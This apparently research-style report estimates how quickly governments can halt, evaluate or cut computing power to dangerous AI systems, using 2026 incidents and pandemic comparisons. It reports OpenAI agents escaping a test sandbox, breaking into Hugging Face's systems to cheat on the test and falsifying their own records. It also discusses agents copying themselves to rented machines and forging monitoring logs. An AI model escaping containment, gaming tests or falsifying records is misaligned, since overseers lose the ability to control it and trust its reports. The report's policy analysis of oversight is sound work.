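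Comparing these 136 days with the American government's one day would be unfair, because Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion before the Commission could use its powers. An investigation is meant to establish whether a company broke the law, and it gives the company a chance to answer. Anthropic had asked for that kind of process in June. The Commission has never tried to restrict a dangerous model that was still running, so how quickly it would do so is unknown. The autumn's events suggest that it would first have to settle some basic legal questions if the danger came from a model still under test.

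### Which results match the pandemic?

The speed of the American order closely fits the pandemic pattern. Commerce had a procedure and people who knew how to use it, and Anthropic could disable its own models without anyone having to build anything first. In this respect the order was much like California's same-day stay-at-home order. Lifting the shutdown also fits the pattern. It required a new safeguard and an agreed test, and took 18 days, about 90 times as long as the shutdown itself. That was still quick compared with ending Title 42, which took more than a year.

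The scope of the old law also shaped the order, as happened with Title 42 and the vaccine-or-test rule. The lawsuit came only after the order took effect, as with most of the fast pandemic measures.

The pandemic cases predicted decision time less well. In June 2026 the government acted within about a day, before anybody had reported harm and without another government to follow. The pandemic cases had suggested that officials would wait until inaction became hard to defend, as British ministers did in 2020. Even so, deciding took about five times as long as delivering.

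Several features of the case may explain the speed. The warning came from Amazon's chief executive, who could call the Treasury secretary directly. Amazon had invested in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet. A few officials could make the decision without consulting other departments, and most of the immediate disruption fell on one company and its customers, whereas a lockdown affects everyone. The administration already distrusted Anthropic, which had argued with the Pentagon earlier in the year about military uses of its models. A warning from an unknown researcher about a company on better terms with the White House might have taken much longer to produce an order.

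One case can't overturn a prediction about what governments tend to do, but the prediction was clearly wrong here. The case also suggests that a government can act too early on weak evidence as well as too late on strong evidence. For a privately held American model whose developer obeys the law, it seems fairly safe to forecast that a halt would take hours to carry out once ordered. The decision to order it could take anywhere from a day to several months.

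### What a halt cannot reach

The June order worked because Anthropic complied and because it had kept the weights private, so everyone who used the models depended on the company or its cloud partners. Neither Anthropic's case nor OpenAI's shows what would happen if a developer refused a legal order. A government would then have to go to the cloud companies or the courts.

A government order cannot halt open-weight models because nobody can recall the published files. Anthropic's later tests included Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which usually publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws as Fable 5 and could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit them. The order therefore removed one source of the capability that Amazon had reported but left others, including several American models that the government did not restrict.

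Foreign developers pose a related problem even when they keep their weights private. American officials could try to block a Chinese company's service in the United States, but they cannot order its engineers to shut it down for the rest of the world. The Chinese government could, but it would make its own judgement about the danger. A worldwide halt would need decisions from at least two governments, and it would not be complete until the slowest of them had acted.

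Copies of a model outside the developer's control are even harder to halt. If thieves take a model's weights, or a model copies itself to rented machines, the danger can continue after the developer switches off every server it owns. Officials also may not know whom to contact. After the July break-in, OpenAI took four days to trace the intruders to its own agents, and until then no government could have known which company to send an order to.

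Perez's study estimates how often people stop an AI system that is causing harm. Two language models coded some 1,400 reported incidents and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms, and mostly technical for agents, meaning AI systems that take actions on their own. The percentages are rough because press reports and language models can both be wrong about what happened.

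A letter like the one of 12 June would also do little about a model that is dangerous inside its developer's own systems. That letter restricted who could use the two models but did not require Anthropic to stop running them, and American employees could apparently have kept using them. In a loss-of-control emergency, the model may have no customers yet, and cutting off public access would leave it running on the developer's systems.

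## How fast can a suspect AI system be evaluated in an emergency?

An emergency evaluation can take from hours to months. This depends mostly on what officials need to know and whether people who can investigate already have access to the system. In July 2026, engineers used AI to sort through the traces of an attack within hours. A fuller account of the same attack took more than a month, and a government that first had to hire and vet new experts would need even longer.

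The speed of evaluation also affects halts, because officials who can't tell how dangerous a model is will struggle to decide whether to stop it and, later, whether to allow it back into use.

### What evaluators need to find out

The simplest thing to evaluate is what the model can do. Evaluators give it tasks of known difficulty, such as finding flaws in software, and count how many it completes. If they already have the tasks and access to the model, they can run hundreds of tests at once. They may still underestimate the model if they give it poor tools or too little time.

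Safeguards are harder to test, because many failed bypass attempts don't prove that a safeguard holds, even though a single success proves that it can fail. If each independent attempt had a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that 300 attempts would all fail is about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Evaluators who see 300 failures can therefore be fairly confident only that the success rate is below about 1%, and a rate near 1% may be too high for a model with hundreds of millions of users. This estimate also applies only to the bypass methods they tried.

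After an incident, evaluators need to reconstruct what the system did and why. In July 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, set out what this requires, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR said investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete records of their actions, interview staff and search the training data. It thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

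This work takes access, qualified staff, prepared tests and computing power. Staff who work with secret tests also need a security clearance, or official permission to see classified information. Somebody also has to decide what result would count as too dangerous. This threshold is easy to overlook because evaluators can start without it, but they can't easily finish without it, as Anthropic found in June when it had to satisfy several agencies in turn.

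### A secret test in 60 days

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 was partly an attempt to set a threshold. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests), decide the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary arrangement for up to 30 days of early access.

The White House said it met the 1 August deadline. Two days later, Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

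If the White House is right, 60 days was fairly quick for building something new and close to the 50-day median for the Federal Reserve's new lending schemes. But a test has no real effect until somebody uses it to evaluate a model. Agencies may have done that in secret, so the delivery time is unknown.

The benchmark also covers only part of what an emergency might require. The Federal Register text calls for tests of cyber capabilities but not for a similar threshold for biological weapons or loss of control. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that the framework leaves out open models. The 30-day window suits a planned launch much better than a model already in use or one its developer never meant to release.

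Another objection, from the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation proposes adding assessors from research centres that already work for the Defense Department. It accepts that this would take longer, but considers the delay manageable because these centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That seems right for a planned launch, but in an emergency officials might have to act on the first result and get the second opinion afterwards.

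### From the first warning to an explanation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for ways to cheat on the test. Several organisations then had to work out what had happened.

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents first break into Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
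| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI system | 5 |
| 19 July | A security alert starts OpenAI's investigation | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline | 16 |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees to an outside investigation | 18 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | 46 |

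Hugging Face had the attackers' traces but did not know whose system had left them. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that its AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when such work would usually take days. Its staff had first tried leading commercial models, but those models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. The staff then switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, and the company now advises others to have one ready before an incident. That speed applies only to the first analysis, since Elastic, a security company, dates the detailed timeline to 27 July.

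OpenAI had warnings much earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. In its technical report, OpenAI says that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. That was 55 days before the company connected its agents to the attack. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of an internal system. They made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

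OpenAI had the records, experts and computing power throughout, but no procedure for bringing the warnings to one person who could see what they meant together. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July. At the time, each warning could be mistaken for an ordinary security fault. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate when it already understood the incident.

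### Six days of work in four weeks

OpenAI (2026) named METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, as outside investigators on 29 July. Two METR employees and one from Redwood started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. They published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), 28 days later, after three visits totalling six days. They also wrote and revised drafts elsewhere, but spent much of the remaining time waiting for data and for OpenAI's comments.

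The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and received about 200 more during the first visit. On 3 August they proposed collecting a much broader set, but OpenAI chose to proceed with the existing data because collecting the rest would take substantial extra time. The investigators then found that their transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at roughly 30%. On 15 August it provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, raising coverage to just over 90% of activity on the agents' main message board.

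The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, which an earlier search for deception had missed. Publishing the first draft when they finished it on 1 August would have saved 25 days, but readers would not have known that the records were partly unreliable.

The three investigators could not have read all the transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Wijk and colleagues say the work would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI. But the agents made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part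 in the attack, so the investigators also could not rule out that it was misleading them.

Comments and redactions took up most of the final week. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators say they disclosed any removals that were important to their conclusions. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also limited the review to certain dates. The agreed questions did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

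The investigators couldn't experiment with the main model behind the attack either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous system, but METR considers such experiments necessary for a full investigation. An emergency plan would have to allow for both containment and investigation, perhaps by keeping one copy of the model in a secure place where investigators can run it.

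### Are standing teams faster?

CAISI already had staff and methods when officials needed them in June. It checked Fable 5's new safeguards during the 18 days the model was offline, and it tested GPT-5.6 in the 13 days between its restricted launch and public release. Both periods included negotiations, and some testing may have started earlier, so they are only a rough measure of CAISI's speed.

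Both periods were shorter than the 28 days of the outside investigation, but this is weak evidence that standing teams are faster. CAISI had to judge whether particular models and safeguards were acceptable, while METR and Redwood had to reconstruct what about 1,200 agents had done over several days. The outside team was also experienced and started within hours of reaching an agreement, but it lacked complete data.

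Preparing tests in advance should still save time, because evaluators can't easily design a good chemistry test during a chemical emergency. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of models used in chemistry. It came out of a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The extra "S" in the title reflects CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

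CAISI might not cope with several emergencies at once. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it is tiny, has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research. Its staff have also begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Closer contact with the White House might speed up decisions. But a company or foreign government that suspects political influence may not accept CAISI's verdict, which would make a quick evaluation much less useful.

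A standing team also needs secure machines so that it can safely run a model it suspects can escape. The Hugging Face attack began during a test, in an environment that OpenAI had designed to be isolated. Wijk and colleagues also link to an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI's British counterpart, on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. If secure machines don't exist yet, building them could take longer than the tests.

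### Hiring experts during a crisis

Most of the people who could help are outside government. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, looked at how quickly the US government could bring them in. It found that federal teams with the right skills were often small and overextended.

Even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, according to the full report, which the Institute for Law & AI helped write. A "secret" clearance typically takes several more months, and the highest levels can take from six months to over a year. Suppose hiring an expert takes four months and clearing them takes eight. The expert could start after eight months if the two run at the same time, or after twelve if clearance can't begin until hiring is finished, and in either case the emergency would probably be over by then.

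The rules also exclude many of the people an agency would want. One law lets agencies borrow outside staff and share the cost of their salaries, but it excludes staff from for-profit companies, which employ many of the leading specialists. Agencies can appoint private-sector experts as consultants, but not to do work that regular employees already do. Many of these jobs would require clearances that only US citizens can get. Many specialists own shares in AI companies, and conflict-of-interest rules could require them to sell those shares even if they serve for only a few weeks.

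These waits apply to people who must formally join the government or see its secrets. Officials can get some help much sooner. Anthropic's engineers worked with government specialists within days of the June order, and OpenAI gave outside investigators access on the day they reached an agreement. But Anthropic's engineers had a stake in the result, and the outside investigators had to accept OpenAI's limits on their questions. A government can't get independent experts with full access as quickly.

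O'Brien and colleagues make six proposals. The most ambitious, and in their view perhaps the only one that could close the gap by itself, is a national AI reserve corps. Its members would already have clearances, train together and join the government for short periods in a crisis. Agencies could also put experts on retainer through "zero-hour" contracts, list the specialists they already employ and train recruiters to judge technical candidates. The other two proposals are a new power to hire private-sector specialists, which would need action by Congress or the federal personnel office, and a faster clearance process.

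The June executive order dealt with a small part of the problem. It gave the personnel office 60 days to expand an existing hiring route for cybersecurity specialists, but included no provision for clearing outside AI experts faster.

### Deciding without a trusted test

The American shortage of working coronavirus tests in February 2020 shows what can happen when evaluation is the slowest part of a response. Officials who can't tell who is infected can either restrict everybody or wait, and both can do harm. The Commerce Department faced the same choice over Fable 5 and chose the broad restriction.

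The earlier rule for acting under uncertainty shows how good a test must be to help. Under that example's 10% threshold, officials who have no test and put the chance of real danger at 20% should order a halt.

Now suppose officials have a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, for dangerous and safe models alike. Of 100 such models, 20 are dangerous and 80 are safe. The test clears 72 of the safe ones and 2 of the dangerous ones. A model that passes therefore has a 2/74 chance of being dangerous, or about 3%, and they can leave it running.

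A test that is right only 60% of the time clears 48 safe models and 8 dangerous ones. A model that passes still has an 8 in 56 chance of being dangerous, or about 14%. Officials should therefore halt a model whether it passes or fails, so the test doesn't help them decide even if it takes only a minute.

### How AI tests differ from medical tests

The weeks it took to fix the CDC's faulty COVID-19 test kits are a poor guide to how long a faulty AI test would delay a response. Testing an AI system doesn't require anyone to manufacture kits or send them to laboratories. Evaluators can copy a test to several teams at once, and if one team finds a mistake, everyone can have the corrected version the same day.

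AI can also do much of the evaluation work. South Korea had to train dozens of laboratories to expand its testing tenfold, whereas OpenAI raised the amount of text its outside investigators could process tenfold by changing a limit on their accounts. The increase, from 40 million to 400 million words or word fragments per minute, took about two weeks. The investigators' understanding did not grow tenfold, because people still had to check the results, and the AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

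Evaluators can test an open-weight model wherever they have suitable hardware. To test a closed model, they need the developer's permission or a legal power to demand access, and the executive order did not create such a power. A developer that refused, or gave access to only part of its records, could delay an evaluation much more than a shortage of computing power.

AI systems can also interfere with a test in ways a virus can't. A model may behave well because it recognises the test, and the agents in the July incident falsified some of their own records. Investigators found falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small experiments and easy to spot, but a more capable model might hide them better, so evaluators would need records that the model can't alter.

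Developers can also change a model or its safeguards during an evaluation. In June, for example, agencies rejected Anthropic's first fix and had to assess another. Automated tests are quick to repeat, but people still have to look for weaknesses the change introduced.

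## How fast can access to computing power be restricted?

American officials can stop a sale of AI chips to a foreign buyer on the day they decide to, but they took years to limit how Chinese companies rent the same chips over the internet. If the companies involved refuse to help, officials may have no quick lawful way to shut down a system that is already running.

The three ways of restricting access to compute have different requirements. To stop a sale, officials need authority over the seller, which export control law gives them. To cut off a renter, they also need to know who the renter is and who owns it. To stop a running system, somebody has to find the machines it is using and have the right to disconnect them.

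### New chip sales

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most US export controls, can act by letter or by rule. An "is-informed" letter, like the one it sent to Anthropic in June, binds only the company that receives it. A deputy assistant secretary or a designee can issue one, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

A rule binds every exporter, and US agencies normally publish a draft and consider comments before issuing one. An interim final rule, however, can take effect before the public has commented. For its latest chip rule, the bureau relied on the 2018 Export Control Reform Act to skip prior comment, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). According to another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs, a rule restricting the high-speed memory that AI chips need took effect on 2 December 2024,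 three days before the government officially published it, although companies had until the end of the month to comply for some items.

A notice to a single company can work just as fast. On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. Five days later, officials said the requirement would last indefinitely, according to a company filing quoted by TipRanks. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported that Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, partly for stock it could no longer sell in China. Some major customers heard nothing for about a week, according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express' *Nvidia kept some China customers in the dark*.

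The decision to restrict the H20 took longer. Two members of Congress had called for tighter chip controls on 30 January 2025, 69 days before the notice, according to the footnotes of a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. The same footnotes cite a 9 April NPR story that the administration had backed away from restricting the H20. The government notified Nvidia of the restriction the same day.

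The H20 restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. Commerce also restricted exports of chip-design software to China in May 2025 and lifted the restriction on 2 July, according to S&P Global. In January 2026, Commerce began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Officials reversed these restrictions much faster than they ended the Title 42 border order, probably because they only had to start granting licences.

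Evasion of chip restrictions is harder to date than their reversal. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries elsewhere. According to Quartz (2026), the bureau issued guidance clarifying this only on 31 May 2026, about 30 months later, amid questions about whether Chinese companies had obtained chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia. It isn't clear when any such purchases began or how many there were.

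A ban on sales also leaves buyers with the chips they already have. If a company owns 100,000 chips and receives 5,000 more each month, it can still use all 100,000 on the day of a ban. Six months later, it has 23% fewer than the 130,000 it would otherwise have had. In its May guidance, the bureau allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using their chips until further notice. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the bureau didn't define the term or give a timeline. Export controls can therefore slow a rival's progress over months or years, but they would do little in an emergency that lasts a few days.

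### Rented chips

A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could often rent remote access to one in another country. Advisory opinions issued by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2009 and 2014 had left such rentals outside export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley. This gap mattered much more after October 2022, when the United States began its current series of restrictions on advanced chips for China.

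Congress has tried to close the gap with bills that would give the bureau power over remote access. The House passed one in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it (Caixin Global, 2026). The House passed another version, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). That bill was still moving through Congress in late July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026).

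The bureau eventually acted without the bill. It announced a rule on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. The decision time again depends on the starting point:

| Possible start | Time until the announcement |
|---|---|
| October 2022: chip restrictions begin, and renting stays legal | About 49 months |
| 12 January 2026: the House votes to close the gap | 308 days |
| 31 August 2026: DigiTimes reports that officials are weighing limits | 77 days |

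The last date comes from *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026). Even by that count, deciding took about 25 times as long as bringing the rule into force.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The regulations generally treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by choosing not to ask. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including direct and indirect owners. Checking a customer's address is not enough, because a company registered in Singapore may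 have a Chinese parent.

Suppliers also need to know how much computing power these customers get. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If a data centre takes on such customers after it has received its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. Recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies are exempt.

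Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that the bureau has limited power over chips already abroad and relies largely on threatening to block further exports. The rule is too new to judge how well it works.

The rule came days after the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive had drawn attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspected of passing on Nvidia chips. That fits the pandemic pattern of officials acting once inaction becomes hard to defend. But the rule is 132 pages long, and officials were already considering limits in August, so the scandal probably affected when the rule was issued more than whether it was. The bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs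 China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another agency write one of the bureau's rules.

The bureau may not have needed the new law that Congress was debating, since it found a way to regulate the chips instead of their rental. If so, restrictions were delayed for most of those years because no one had decided to impose them. But the new approach is untested in court, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about past rentals contestable.

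The rule is also poorly suited to emergencies. It works through exports, so it gives officials little power over chips that never leave the United States. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so a dangerous system could easily stay below the threshold. A cloud company can close a suspect account within minutes, much faster than any licence decision, if it knows which account to close and is willing to act.

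### Systems that are already running

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper published in October, concludes that if everything else failed, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity fast enough.

The paper treats a power cut as the last of six steps because it is the most costly and least precise. First, the developer or the company using the model should notice the problem and either disconnect the system from the network or shut down the model. If they can't, the data centre's operator can close the facility. Officials could also try to make internet companies cut the data centre's connections, and officials would turn to the electricity supply only after that.

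The earlier steps mostly depend on private companies choosing to act. If a data centre's operator refuses, officials would realistically need a court to compel it, which takes time. To force network companies to disconnect a site, they would have to reach many separate firms, using legal powers that Colgan and colleagues consider unsuitable, untested or both. Officials may also be slow to agree that a system is out of control, and the developer may hesitate for commercial or legal reasons. Cutting off grid power is even less reliable because of physical obstacles, such as finding the right site and dealing with its backup power.

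The paper uses a hypothetical case to show how the earlier steps could fail. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed frontier model for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented computing power. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. The original developer can't stop the agent because it has no control over the adapted version or the machines. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent has falsified the records.

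Colgan and colleagues may overstate how much legal limits would slow officials. During the pandemic, American officials used legally doubtful powers first and argued about them in court later, and most companies probably wouldn't want to keep a dangerous system running. They set aside threats to civilisation because people might quickly disregard legal obstacles in that case. Their conclusion is more convincing for a moderately dangerous system, where a company might reasonably dispute the evidence and cutting the power would also affect other customers in the building.

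New authority to shut down AI systems would help only partly. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill within three days of OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security shut down AI models (Collins 2026, *Powerful AI systems can go rogue, behave in extremely dangerous ways*). Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds that even who would decide is unclear, as are what they could shut off and when.

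Companies are also building their own controls. The most powerful systems run across many computers, so no single switch can turn them off, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI told Axios it was aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures would remove the wait for a human decision but risk more false alarms, and they would work only on machines the company controls.

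### Finding the chips and the customers

No US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them, according to The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Staff who know which machines a customer rents can disconnect them within minutes. If nobody knows, the machines have to be found first, so even a clear order can take days or weeks to carry out. American COVID-19 relief payments were similarly delayed when the tax agency lacked people's bank details.

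One proposal is to make chips report their location. In a common design, a trusted server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, then measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If t is the time for the round trip in milliseconds, the distance d in kilometres can't be more than:

d = 200 × t / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply shows very little about where the chip is, because the network may have caused the delay.

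Remote location checks could show that a chip sold to Malaysia had moved to another continent, but not who was using it or for what. Someone would have to pay for trusted servers in many regions, and chips already in use might need new software or be unsuitable. Owners could object that the records reveal where they do sensitive work. A remote reporting channel also gives hackers another target, especially if it can switch the chip off.

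The Future Society also supports people developing ways to monitor the electricity grid. Such monitoring might help find a large training site, which uses a great deal of power. It would probably be less useful for finding a running system because, as Colgan and colleagues note, the sites that can run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that can train one.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify and record the identity of foreign customers, and to report when foreigners used their services to train large models that could help hackers. The proposal carried out an executive order issued three years earlier, in January 2021, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024). Cloud companies would then have had another year to build their identification systems, Mondaq reported. In March 2025,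 the department still had not made the rule final, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

The main objection was the burden of the checks. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* compares them to those that banks must carry out, and notes that the draft also covered services far removed from AI training, such as those that translate web addresses. According to Caixin Global, the technology industry raised similar concerns about the Remote Access Security Act, expecting stricter identity checks and monitoring to raise costs and reduce privacy.

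A narrower rule could avoid much of this by covering only the far smaller group of customers who rent large numbers of advanced chips. But it would miss small systems, and even an accurate record of a customer's name wouldn't show what the customer was running. To find that out, officials would need the customer's cooperation or much more intrusive monitoring.

### An estimate for one suspect system

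Suppose investigators trace attacks on several hospitals to an AI agent running in an American data centre. A small firm rents the chips, and the developer of the original model can't control the firm's version. How long would it take to disconnect the agent?

The estimate below allows 24 hours for the decision and 5 hours for the operator's legal check, roughly as in the June order against Anthropic. The other figures are assumptions.

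| Step | Hours if the operator cooperates | Hours if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Officials decide to act | 24 | 24 |
| The operator's lawyers check the request | 5 | – |
| Officials gather evidence for a court | – | 72 |
| A judge issues an order | – | 48 |
| Staff identify the firm's machines | 12 | 12 |
| Staff disconnect them | 1 | 1 |

If the operator cooperates, its lawyers and technicians can work at the same time, so the 5-hour legal check adds no time to the 12 hours needed to identify the machines. The total is 24 + 12 + 1 = 37 hours.

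If the operator refuses, each step has to wait for the one before, so the total is 24 + 72 + 48 + 12 + 1 = 157 hours, or about six and a half days. Gathering evidence and getting legal authority take 120 of those hours. An appeal could add more time if a court suspended the order until the appeal was decided.

Poor customer records would increase both totals. Suppose the firm rents through a reseller, and identifying its machines takes 96 hours instead of 12. OpenAI took about that long in July to trace the Hugging Face intruders to its own agents. A cooperative operator would then need 121 hours in all, or about five days, mostly because of the missing data. If the operator refused, the total would be 241 hours, or about ten days.

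The decision could easily take longer than a day, because the June order was unusually quick. If officials spent a week deciding, every total would rise by 144 hours. The estimate also assumes the agent runs in only one data centre. If investigators found it in a second, they might be able to reuse the evidence, but they would have to deal with another operator and perhaps another court.

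## What preparation moves a slow task into the fast group?

Countries that had prepared for a pandemic probably lost fewer people to COVID-19, but the evidence took years to appear and is still weak. Governments that want to prepare for an AI emergency also have to work out which preparations will save time and which only look good on paper, preferably before a crisis.

### Did prepared countries do better?

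The Global Health Security Index, which came out in October 2019, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their readiness for epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit, using 140 questions on subjects such as laboratories, emergency plans and health care. The United States came first with 83.5, about twice the average of 40.2.

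The ranking soon looked wrong. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared countries' scores with how soon they found their first case and how many people per million had died by 1 July 2020. The scores were little help in predicting either. Countries with more travellers arriving from infected Chinese cities found their first case sooner, almost regardless of score. Countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per million, with a correlation of 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

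But countries with good laboratories also count more of their dead, and rich countries have more old people, who are much more likely to die of COVID-19. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for these distortions one at a time. At 300 days after a country's first reported case, a 10% higher score went with a 3% higher rate of reported deaths. When the paper corrected for missing data, the death rate was 7% lower, and when it also adjusted for age, the rate was 10% lower. Only the last result could be distinguished from chance, and only barely.

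Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made similar corrections for 183 countries. They started from excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without a pandemic, and calculated a ratio for each country:

ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected if people of each age had died at the US rate

A country that had 15,000 excess deaths, where American rates would have produced 10,000, has a ratio of 1.5. The correlation between preparedness scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before the adjustment for age and −0.39 after it, so better-prepared countries tended to do better. With income held constant, a score 5 points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

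That result disappeared when the team used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on officially reported deaths. NTI also helped write this study of its own index, according to the GHS Index website. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) adjusted for age, income and other factors in 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. It did find fewer infections in countries whose people trusted the government and one another.

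Wealth may explain much of what remains. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries and found that higher index scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened, and mostly lost statistical significance, when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. The index may therefore partly measure how rich and well governed a country is. But Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked only at major EU countries and Britain, where differences in wealth are smaller, and found that the correlation between index scores and death rates went from 0.52 early in the pandemic to −0.55 by July 2021. Early deaths may have depended more on where the virus arrived first.

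These studies are a weak test of whether preparation saves time, because deaths depend on much more than how quickly institutions deliver. A country can have excellent laboratories and still lock down too late. Institutions that repeated a task, like the Federal Reserve after 2008 and South Korea after MERS, are better evidence about speed.

### A plan on paper and a working capacity

A plan sets out who should do what, while a working capacity means those people have the equipment, have done the task before and could do it again tomorrow. The country data don't clearly show that this difference matters. In the figures from Ledesma and colleagues, having a national emergency plan correlated at −0.23 with the death ratio. Exercising such plans correlated at only −0.12, which could be chance.

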